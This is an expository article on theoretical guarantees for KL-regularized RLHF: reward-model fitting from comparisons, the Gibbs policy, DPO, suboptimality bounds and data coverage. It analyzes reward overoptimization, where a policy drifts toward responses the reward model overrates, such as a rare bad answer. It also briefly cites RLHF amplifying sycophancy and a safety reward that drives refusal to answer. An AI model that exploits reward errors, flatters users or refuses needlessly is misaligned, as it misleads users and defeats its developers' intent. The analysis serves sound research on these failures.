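# Theoretical guarantees for KL-regularized RLHF under reward-model error and limited preference data

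## Learning from comparisons and optimizing with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of several answers is better. It suits goals that people recognize more easily than they can specify, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgments, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is fit to a limited number of comparisons, it misjudges some answers, and training can push the language model toward those answers. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point. Since 2023, researchers have studied how good a model trained with this penalty is guaranteed to be, by the standard people care about, when the reward model has errors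 and comparisons are scarce.

RLHF is now only one stage of a model's post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between supervised training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The theory concerns the RLHF stage, where the reward only approximates what people want.

### The three steps

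A user supplies a text prompt x, and the model returns a text response y. The model's policy π gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x).

RLHF starts from a reference policy, π_ref, that can already follow instructions. It is usually a pretrained model that developers have trained further on examples of good answers. π_ref typically generates the responses that people compare. It stays fixed during the later optimization, and the KL penalty measures how far the new policy moves from it.

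People then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model that made this recipe standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and that the reward model's training set contained 33,000 prompts. Simpler goals can require less data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) needed only 5,000 human choices, each picking the best of four continuations, to make a model write in a more positive or more descriptive style. They used 60,000 for summarization.

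In the last step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reviews these responses, so where the comparison data don't determine which response is better, the scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates.

### From comparisons to a reward model

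Most of the theory assumes that a true reward r(x, y) exists, a number for how good a response really is, and that people's choices reflect it with noise. The Bradley-Terry model gives the noise a precise form. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reward difference is the log odds of the preference.

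Maximum-likelihood fitting reverses the formula by finding, among the functions that the reward model can represent, the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(x, preferred) − r̂(x, rejected)) over the data. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first, the best-fitting reward difference is log(73/27), or about 1. Real data sets seldom repeat a pair so often, so the fit has to pool evidence across prompts and responses that the model treats as similar.

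The comparisons are quite noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of reward, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. OpenAI's team set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

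Most guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles in which people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, also prove results for a general preference model, which assigns a preference probability to each pair directly, without an underlying reward.

### The penalty and the policy that maximizes it

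Suppose we train the policy only to maximize its expected score under r̂. The best policy then puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This happens even when the reward is perfect, because variety does not increase expected reward. When the reward is wrong, the outcome can be worse. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a "safety reward" whose maximizer tends to avoid answering at all.

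The remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the trained policy writes something the reference never would. A policy that always gives one response to which the reference assigns probability 0.001 has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Making a rare response certain is thus fairly cheap, because the charge grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

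The regularized value of a policy is its expected reward minus the charge:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with both terms averaged over prompts. The penalty coefficient beta sets the price of distance. A small beta means strong optimization of the reward. In training, r̂ takes the place of r.

This objective has an exact maximizer, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out the derivation. Fix a prompt and reweight the reference by the exponential of the reward:

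π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy π, the quantity to maximize is the average over its own responses of r − beta · log(π/π_ref). Since r equals beta · log exp(r/beta), this is the average of −beta · log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/beta))]. The denominator is Z(x) · π_r, so

J(π) = beta · log Z(x) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_r).

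The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique maximizer. Theorists call it the Gibbs policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update in which the reference is the prior and exp(r/beta) serves as the evidence.

The derivation also shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly beta · KL(π ‖ π_r). The same identity appears as a lemma in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), and much of the newer theory relies on it. It also follows from the formula, as Wu and colleagues show, that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy raises or lowers any response's reference probability by at most a factor of exp(1/beta). This limit is 2.7 at beta = 1 and about 22,000 at beta = 0.1.

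The Gibbs policy depends on the reward and beta only through their ratio, so a value of beta means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to variance 1 on responses from the reference policy and used a beta of 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. For their style tasks, they adjusted beta during training to hold the KL divergence at 6 or 10 nats, because runs with the same beta sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

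Practitioners disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several groups that report better results without it in reinforcement learning on task rewards. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) acknowledges that a fixed reference can hold a model back, but argues that removing the penalty is often unwise because language models choose among a vast number of outputs and get sparse rewards. The guarantees for the regularized value require a positive beta, so they don't apply when the penalty is removed.

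### DPO: the same formula without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the Gibbs formula backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

r(x, y) = beta · log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + beta · log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is intractable in practice because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But the term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only reward differences. The likelihood of the comparisons can then be written in terms of the policy, and DPO maximizes it directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. If the policy class is rich enough, the result is the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward, which is also the target of the two-stage method.

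Despite the equivalence, some theorems about RLHF with an explicit reward model do not apply to DPO. The proofs in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) require rewards to lie in a fixed range. The paper notes that developers can clip a reward model's scores to that range, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

### A whole response as one action

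RLHF theory mostly treats a complete response as a single action, although a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reinforcement learning has a full theory of sequential decisions. A prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, the policy picks a response, the response receives a score, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice depends on a context but does not influence the next one.

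The bandit simplification fits the standard set-up well because the reward model scores complete responses and a response does not determine the next prompt. The KL penalty fits too. Implementations usually apply the score at the end of the response and spread the penalty over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. The bandit fits conversations of several turns less well, because one answer shapes the next question.

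A larger idealization is that Xiong and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, assume an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward function. No one can compute that policy for a large model by listing every response, so PPO approximates it through sampling and repeated small updates. Ziegler and colleagues checked this approximation on a small model with a known reward. After two million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, the policy earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The theorems therefore account for error from the reward model but not from incomplete training.

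### What a theorem can bound

The suboptimality gap is the amount by which the learned policy's value falls below that of a comparison policy. This gap depends on how value is defined. Older theory used the true reward alone, so the ideal policy always picks the best response. Xiong and colleagues used the KL-regularized value instead, for which the ideal policy is the Gibbs policy for the true reward. The gap to this ideal equals beta times the learned policy's KL divergence from it.

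A policy with a small regularized gap can still have a large gap in raw reward. By the definition of J, the raw gap against any comparison policy π is at most the regularized gap plus beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose the comparison policy always gives one particular 100-token response, and the reference assigns each of its tokens probability 0.6. The divergence is then about 51 nats. At beta = 0.1 the extra term is 5.1, which makes the bound useless if rewards run from 0 to 1. The extra term is much smaller for a comparison policy that spreads over many good responses. If good responses have total probability 0.1 under the reference, and the comparison policy is the reference restricted to them, the divergence is log 10 and the extra term is 0.23.

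Sample complexity and regret are both defined in terms of the gap. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient to make the gap at most epsilon with high probability. Regret applies when the learner collects comparisons as it goes, and is the sum of the gaps of the policies used in all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap shrinks toward zero.

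### A rare bad response

For example, the reference policy might respond to some prompt with a bad response with probability 0.001 and a good one otherwise. The true reward is 0 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, but the reward model gives 0 to good responses and +1 to the bad one. This error can easily survive fitting, because 500 comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy have a 37% chance of including no bad response. Theorists call this a failure of coverage.

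The Gibbs policy for this reward model gives the bad response with probability

0.001 · exp(1/beta) / (0.001 · exp(1/beta) + 0.999).

At beta = 1, the bad response's weight grows by a factor of 2.7, and its probability is about 0.27%. The probability rises to 13% at beta = 0.2 and about 96% at beta = 0.1. It reaches 50% near beta = 0.145, where the KL penalty for switching entirely to the bad response, 6.9 nats times beta, equals the one-point gain in score.

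At beta = 1, the policy's average true reward is −0.0027, only slightly below the reference's −0.001. At beta = 0.1, it falls to −0.96, while the reward model's score rises from 0.001 to 0.96. Researchers use the term overoptimization for a fall in true reward as the model's score rises. The regularized gap, measured against the Gibbs policy for the true reward, is 0.003 at beta = 1 and 1.60 at beta = 0.1. The latter gap exceeds the loss in raw reward because it also includes a KL penalty of 0.64.

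This reward model gives the bad response the highest possible score and everything else the lowest, so no reward model with scores between 0 and 1 could produce more bad responses here. At beta = 1, the penalty alone keeps bad responses below 0.3% for any such reward model. At beta = 0.1, they can reach 96%, and any better guarantee has to come from the comparisons.

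## How an error in the reward model becomes a loss for the policy

In the example of the rare bad response, the policy at beta = 0.1 put most of its probability on an overrated response that the reference policy almost never gave. Real reward models make many errors at once, some too high and some too low. The resulting loss depends on where these errors occur as well as how large they are, and an exact formula gives the loss in regularized value.

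Let Δ(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the reward model's error, which is positive when the predicted reward is too high. The learned policy π̂ is the Gibbs policy for r̂, and the optimal policy π* is the Gibbs policy for the true reward r. The formulas below hold for each prompt, and averaging them over prompts gives the gap for the prompt distribution.

### Two average errors and a KL term

Xiong and colleagues begin with some bookkeeping. Write Ĵ for the regularized value with the reward model's score in place of the true reward. The KL penalty is the same in J and Ĵ, so a policy's Ĵ exceeds its J by the average error over its own responses. For any comparison policy π, therefore,

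J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π[Δ] + Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂),

where E_π̂ and E_π are averages over the responses of the two policies. The difference Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Its exact size follows from the fact that every policy falls short of the maximum by beta times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π[Δ] − beta · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The learned policy loses value when the reward model overrates the learned policy's responses or underrates the comparison policy's. The KL term reduces this loss.

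If training stops at a policy π̃ before reaching the Gibbs policy π̂, the formula for the loss uses π̃ instead of π̂ in the first average and adds beta · KL(π̃ ‖ π̂).

### Why the learned policy's average error is hard to control

The comparison policy's average error is fairly easy to bound because the policy does not depend on the preference data, so errors of opposite sign tend to cancel. The learned policy's average error is harder to bound because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the errors and the policy both depend on the same data. Ordinary statistical bounds on an average do not account for this dependence.

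The dependence also has a direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, asked when RLHF makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Their answer rests on a formula that holds for any bounded quantity g(x, y):

E_π̂[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r̂/beta)) / E_ref[exp(r̂/beta)],

where the subscript ref marks averages and covariances over the reference policy's responses. Optimization increases whatever is positively correlated with the exponential of the score.

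Now let g be the error itself. The score is r̂ = r + Δ, so the error is one of its components and usually correlates with it. When beta is large, the right-hand side is approximately

(Var_ref(Δ) + Cov_ref(r, Δ)) / beta.

The variance is positive whenever the error differs between responses, and it shifts the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. The covariance between the error and the true reward can offset this. For example, a reward model that shrinks all reward differences by the same factor scores good responses too low relative to bad ones, and yields the same policy as a correct reward model with a larger beta. This offset is absent when the error is unrelated to response quality.

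Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy, independently of the true reward. The reference policy's average error is then zero, but the learned policy's average error, E_π̂[Δ], is s²/beta. With s = 0.1, it is 0.1 at beta = 0.1 and 0.5 at beta = 0.02. Developers who checked the reward model on the reference policy's responses would find no bias in either case. One remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of poorly covered responses until no response scores above its true reward, so E_π̂[Δ] cannot be positive.

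### The exact loss

Now let the comparison policy be π*. The two Gibbs policies differ only through the error:

log(π̂(y|x) / π*(y|x)) = Δ(x, y)/beta − c(x),

where c(x) is the log of the ratio of their normalizing constants. The average of the left-hand side over the responses of π̂ is KL(π̂ ‖ π*), and its average over the responses of π* is −KL(π* ‖ π̂). Subtracting one average from the other removes c(x) and leaves

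E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = beta · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + beta · KL(π* ‖ π̂).

The KL term in the decomposition cancels the second divergence, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) = beta · KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

This agrees with the general result that gave the size of the KL term. In the example with normal errors, each divergence contributes s²/(2 · beta), so the gap is half the learned policy's average error, or 0.05 when s and beta are both 0.1. The errors are unrelated to quality, so π̂ gets as much true reward as π*, and the whole 0.05 is extra KL penalty.

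*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the identity in a few lines and calls it a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that when a model cannot represent the Gibbs policy exactly, maximizing the regularized value selects the available policy π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version for sequences of decisions, which suits multi-turn conversations better than the one-response model does. In this version, the loss is beta times the discounted sum of the KL divergences at the states that the learned policy reaches.

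The direction of the divergence matters. A learned policy that drops responses making up half the probability under the optimal policy π*, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, loses only beta · log 2, or about 0.07 at beta = 0.1. A policy that often gives a response that π* almost never gives can lose far more, because the log-ratio for that response is large.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) expresses the same loss through the learned policy and the errors alone:

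J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] + beta · log E_π̂[exp(−Δ/beta)].

In principle, developers could estimate the right-hand side by having people rate the learned policy's responses. But the exponential gives the most weight to responses that the reward model underrates, and a modest sample can miss these because the learned policy seldom produces them.

### From the reward model to the true reward in small steps

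The exact loss still depends on the unknown policy π*, and it does not show directly how the size of the errors matters. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, address this by changing the reward gradually. For t between 0 and 1, let

r_t = (1 − t) · r̂ + t · r,

so that r_0 is the reward model and r_1 the true reward. Let π_t be the Gibbs policy for r_t, and let A(t) be the log of its normalizing constant. Differentiating A brings out the average and the variance of the error over the responses of π_t:

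A′(t) = −E_t[Δ]/beta and A″(t) = Var_t(Δ)/beta².

The constant c(x) in the log-ratio equals A(0) − A(1), so

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = A(1) − A(0) − A′(0).

This is the distance at t = 1 between the curve A and its tangent line at t = 0. Taylor's theorem writes that distance as an integral of the second derivative, and multiplying by beta gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/beta) · ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · Var_t(Δ) dt.

The formula is still exact. The weights 1 − t integrate to one half, which yields the bound

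J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2 · beta)) · max_t Var_t(Δ).

In the normal example, the variance is s² everywhere on the path, and the bound holds with equality. Zhao and colleagues earlier proved a looser bound of 1/beta times the mean squared error under some policy on the path. The newer bound halves the constant and subtracts the mean error before squaring.

If the errors are small relative to beta, the variance of the error under the learned policy alone is enough to bound the gap. A lemma by Liu implies that the gap is at most 0.72 · Var_π̂(Δ)/beta if the largest and smallest errors for a prompt differ by at most beta.

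The path bound also limits the regularized gap of the untrained reference policy. This policy is the Gibbs policy for a reward model that scores every response equally. The error of that reward model has the same variance as the true reward, which is at most 1/4 because the reward lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy's gap is therefore at most 1/(8 · beta), which is 0.125 at beta = 1. A theorem that guarantees only a gap of at most 0.2 at this beta has no practical value, because the reference policy already does better.

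### Which errors cost the most

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt causes no loss, because its variance across responses is zero. A reward model could score every answer to a question five points too high and still lead to the optimal policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same is true for a broad family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. Reward models learned from comparisons can have such errors, because comparisons do not determine the level of the scores. The mean squared error of a reward model can therefore be misleading. It is 25 for the harmless five-point shift, but only 0.004 on the reference policy's responses in the example of the rare bad response.

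When the reward model's errors are well below beta, the policy's loss is roughly proportional to their square, so halving all the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is because π* maximizes J, and near a maximum a small change in the policy has almost no effect on J. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier analyses dropped the KL term from the decomposition and bounded the two average errors separately, which gives a bound proportional to the error itself. But when the errors are small, π̂ and π* are nearly the same policy, so the two averages nearly cancel. The newer theorems get their faster rates from this squared dependence.

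Only the gap in regularized value scales with the square of the reward model's error. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards are 0.1 and 0, and beta is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the better response 73% of the time. If the reward model understates the difference in rewards by 0.01, the learned policy gives the better response 71% of the time. This policy loses 0.002 of true reward, but its KL penalty is also smaller, which offsets most of that loss and leaves a regularized gap of about 0.0001. Halving the error to 0.005 divides the regularized gap by four but the loss of true reward by only two.

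The decomposition caps the gap at the error's range, the distance between the largest and smallest error for the prompt, because two averages of the error cannot differ by more than that. If only the range is known, the path bound becomes range²/(8 · beta), which is worse than the cap once the range exceeds 8 · beta. Liu finds a similar division between large and small errors for sequences of decisions, where the loss becomes quadratic once the error falls below beta.

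The costliest errors can lie where the labelled data are thinnest. The bound uses the variance under the policies π_t, whereas the comparisons usually come from the reference policy. The main theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues connects the two. If ρ is the distribution of the labelled responses, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2 · beta)) · C · Var_ρ(Δ),

where C, the coverage factor, is the largest value of π_t(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over all responses and all t. They use this theorem to choose which responses people should label. When ρ is the reference policy and rewards run from 0 to 1, C can be as large as exp(1/beta). Developers can estimate Var_ρ(Δ) from held-out labels, but C depends on the true reward through the path, so those labels leave it largely undetermined.

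### The rare bad response, step by step

In the example, the error is 2 on the bad response and 0 on good responses. The reference policy gives the bad response with probability 0.001. At beta = 0.1, the learned policy gives it 95.7% of the time, while the optimal policy gives it about once in 22 million responses.

The average error is 0.002 under the reference policy, 2 × 0.957 = 1.91 under the learned policy, and practically zero under the optimal policy. The optimal policy nearly always gives a good response, while the learned policy does so with probability 0.043, so KL(π* ‖ π̂) is log(1/0.043), or about 3.14 nats. Multiplying this by beta, which is 0.1, gives a KL term of 0.31. The regularized gap is therefore 1.91 − 0.31 = 1.60. The identity gives the same answer, since KL(π̂ ‖ π*) is 16.0 nats and 0.1 × 16.0 = 1.60.

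The variance of the error changes greatly along the path:

| t | Score r_t of the bad response | Its probability under π_t | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model) | +1 | 95.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.155 | +0.69 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | +0.5 | 13% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 1 (true reward) | −1 | 0.000005% | 0.0000002 |

Halfway along the path, all responses have the same score, so π_t is the reference policy. The variance there is 250 times smaller than at its peak, near t = 0.155. The peak can't be inferred from the variance at either end of the path either. The condition on Liu's lemma fails because the errors have a range of 2, which is 20 times beta. If we ignored the condition and used the variance under the learned policy, the result would be 0.72 × 0.17/0.1, or about 1.2, which is less than the true gap.

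At beta = 0.1, the path bound gives 1.00/(2 × 0.1) = 5. The version with the coverage factor gives 19, because the learned policy gives the bad response 957 times as often as the reference does. Both are worse than the simple cap of 2, the range of the error, so the variance bounds are useless under this strong optimization. They are informative under the milder optimization at beta = 1, where both give 0.0054 for a true gap of 0.0031.

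Only 0.2% of response pairs drawn from the reference policy contain a bad response, so developers would need to test the reward model on about 1,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Making the bad response rarer helps little. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a general version of this example, in which the mean squared error under the reference policy is proportional to the probability of a bad response. If that probability were a thousand times smaller, the mean squared error would be too, and the test would require about 1.5 million pairs. But the beta at which the bad response makes up half of the learned policy's output would fall only from 0.145 to 0.072.

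## What a limited set of comparisons can establish

The formulas for the policy's loss take the reward model's error Δ as given. Fitting the reward model to comparisons keeps this error small only on average, over pairs like those that people judged. In the example of the rare bad response, 300 comparisons use 600 responses drawn from the reference policy, and the probability that none of them is the bad response is 0.999^600, or about 55%.

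### The error bound for a linear reward

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error in estimating a true reward of the form r(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩. φ(x, y) is a known list of d features of the response, such as the last-layer activations of a pretrained model, and θ* contains their unknown weights. Maximum-likelihood fitting gives an estimate θ̂ of θ*. The linear model is a simplification in which only the last layer is trained, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

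Let z_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) · Σ_i ⟨θ̂ − θ*, z_i⟩² ≤ constant · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² · n), where γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)).

The left-hand side is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences over the n labelled pairs. Theorists write it as a squared norm of θ̂ − θ*. This norm does not measure error along any combination of features that is the same for both responses in every pair. B is the largest reward difference that the model class allows between two compared responses.

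The error grows with the number of features, d, because each feature adds a weight to estimate. The failure probability δ matters much less. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) only from 3 to 7, which is negligible if d is in the thousands.

The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in the labels. Fitting minimizes the average of −log σ(u), where u is the predicted reward difference in favor of the preferred response. The second derivative of −log σ(u) is σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), which is at least γ while u stays between −B and B. If the labels matched their probabilities exactly, the minimum would lie at θ*. Chance deviations in the labels create a slope at θ*, and its square is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n because n independent deviations average out in each of d directions. Since the curvature offsets this slope, the minimum shifts from θ* by at most roughly the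 slope divided by γ. Squaring this distance gives the bound.

### Why nearly one-sided comparisons carry little information

The factor γ reflects how much information a comparison provides when one response is much better than the other. The table shows how many times people would have to compare the same two responses to estimate their reward difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| True reward difference | Share preferring the better response | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | 1/γ² if B equals this difference |
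|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 23,000 |

If 100 people compare two responses, they all agree with probability 51% when the rewards differ by 5 and 78% when the rewards differ by 6. A unanimous vote therefore hardly distinguishes the two cases. By contrast, increasing the difference from 0 to 1 raises the expected number of votes for the response with the increased reward from 50 to 73.

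Developers can't avoid this problem by rescaling rewards, because the labellers' consistency sets the scale in the Bradley-Terry model. But typical comparisons are far from one-sided. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.7 if the difference were the same for every pair.

The bound's factor of 1/γ² overstates how much one-sided comparisons increase the error. For a single pair, the squared error is about 1/(γ · n), as in the third column. The bound is larger because its proof combines the weakest possible curvature with the largest possible label noise, whereas one-sided comparisons have weak curvature but little noise.

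Even at B = 1, the bound can be useless at realistic sizes. With d = 4,096, a common width for a model with several billion weights, and one ranking for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the right-hand side is about 3.2 times the unspecified constant. By comparison, a reward model that scores every response equally has a squared error of at most 1 if true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound improves if the feature differences span only k directions, because the same proof then works with k in place of d. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text lie on a low-dimensional surface.

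### Reward models that are not linear

When the reward is not linear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues' method leaves an error term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. The term depends on how strongly the reward function curves as the weights change, and they leave removing it as an open problem. Zhao, Ye and colleagues avoid it by bounding errors in reward differences without first bounding errors in the weights.

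Their bound replaces d with a measure of the size of the whole function class. The covering number N(ε₀) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε₀ of one of them on all prompts and responses. With high probability, the mean squared error of the reward differences is at most of order

exp(B) · (log(N(ε₀)/δ)/n + ε₀).

The logarithm arises because a wrong function can fit the labels better than the true one only by chance. The probability of this falls exponentially in n times the squared error of the function's predicted probabilities. With N candidates, the probability that any of them does so is at most N times as large, so the best-fitting function is unlikely to have a squared error well above log(N/δ)/n.

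The factor exp(B) is of order 1/γ, which agrees with the table's third column. One step of the proof, as printed, supports only exp(2B). Bounding the differences between the square roots of the probabilities, which already appear in the proof, gives exp(B).

For linear rewards, log N(ε₀) is about d log(1/ε₀), so the general bound nearly matches the linear one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains a bound of the same order using bracketing numbers, which count the pairs of functions needed to enclose each preference probability from below and above.

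These counts become enormous for neural networks. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes a finite class of reward functions, which any reward model stored on a computer satisfies. With 6 billion weights of 16 bits each, the number of functions in the class, N, could be as large as 2^(96 billion), and log N as large as 67 billion. The theorems then guarantee nothing with tens of thousands of comparisons, unless training is effectively limited to a much smaller class, such as small changes to a pretrained model. They also assume that training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood, which no one can ensure for a neural network.

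Developers can test a finished reward model on held-out comparisons, and the precision of this test does not depend on the size of the reward-model class. The test measures only average accuracy on pairs like those in the test set.

### Three measures of coverage

If people compare two responses drawn independently from the reference policy, the expected squared error in the predicted reward difference is 2 · Var_ref(Δ). Any bound on this error therefore also limits the variance in Dandapanthula and colleagues' bound on the policy's loss. The other factor in their bound is coverage, which relates errors under the reference policy to errors under another policy. Theorists measure coverage in three ways.

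The density ratio of a policy π is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If it equals C, the mean squared error under π is at most C times the mean squared error under the reference policy, whatever the pattern of errors.

The error ratio takes into account which errors the function class permits. Let f be the difference between any two reward functions in the class. Then

D²(x, y) = max over f of (f(x, y) − E_ref[f])² / Var_ref(f),

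where E_ref[f] is the mean over the reference policy's responses to x and the variance is an average over prompts. If D² is 100 for some response, two reward functions that typically differ by 0.1 on the reference policy's responses could differ by 1 on this one. Zhao, Ye and colleagues allow for a shift in each prompt's scores, such as the mean here, that comparisons leave undetermined.

For linear rewards, the error ratio leads to the feature norm. Let φ̄(x) be the mean features of the reference policy's responses to x, and let Σ be the covariance of the features around these means. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

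D²(x, y) ≤ (φ(x, y) − φ̄(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x, y) − φ̄(x)),

with equality if the weights can differ in every direction. The norm is large for a response whose features are unusual in a direction in which the data barely vary. Xiong and colleagues derive a version for pairs by dividing the error on a new pair by the error on the labelled ones.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither the density ratio nor the error ratio bounds the other up to a constant. In a variant of one of its examples, a linear reward model has two features, whether an answer is polite and whether it gives sources. One answer in 1,000 has both features, and the rest are equally likely to be plain, only polite or only sourced. A policy that always gives answers with both features has a density ratio of 1,000. The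 error ratio for these answers is only about 8, because people can judge the effect of each feature separately and the model adds the two effects.

This advantage depends on the effects really being additive. If politeness and sources interact, comparisons among the common answers can't reveal it.

The error ratio can also be larger than the density ratio by a factor of order d. This happens when each of many rare responses has its own weight, because the error ratio uses the worst function for each response separately.

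### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

In the example of the rare bad response, the optimal policy at beta = 0.1 has a density ratio of 1.001, so the data have almost perfect single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage is poor, because a policy that always gives the bad response has a density ratio of 1,000. If the reward model can score good and bad responses independently, the error ratio D² is 0.001 for a good response and 999 for the bad one.

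Maximum-likelihood fitting can still fail with such good single-policy coverage, as the learned policy's regularized gap of 1.60 shows. A guarantee for this method requires data covering the policies that reward errors might lead to, and developers don't know these policies in advance. With pessimistic reward estimates, single-policy coverage can be enough.

All-policy coverage is a very strong assumption for language models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* states the density-ratio version, which requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. C must then be at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for 100-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000.

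The paper also uses a weaker condition that applies only to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. But KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so bounding it does little to limit the largest ratio. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.6^100 to a 100-token response. A policy that gives this response a tenth of the time and otherwise matches the reference has a KL divergence of 4.8 nats, but its density ratio for that response is about 10^21. Zhao, Ye and colleagues allow divergences up to 2B/beta in their version, which is 20 nats at B = 1 and beta = 0.1.

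### Gaps that more comparisons can fill

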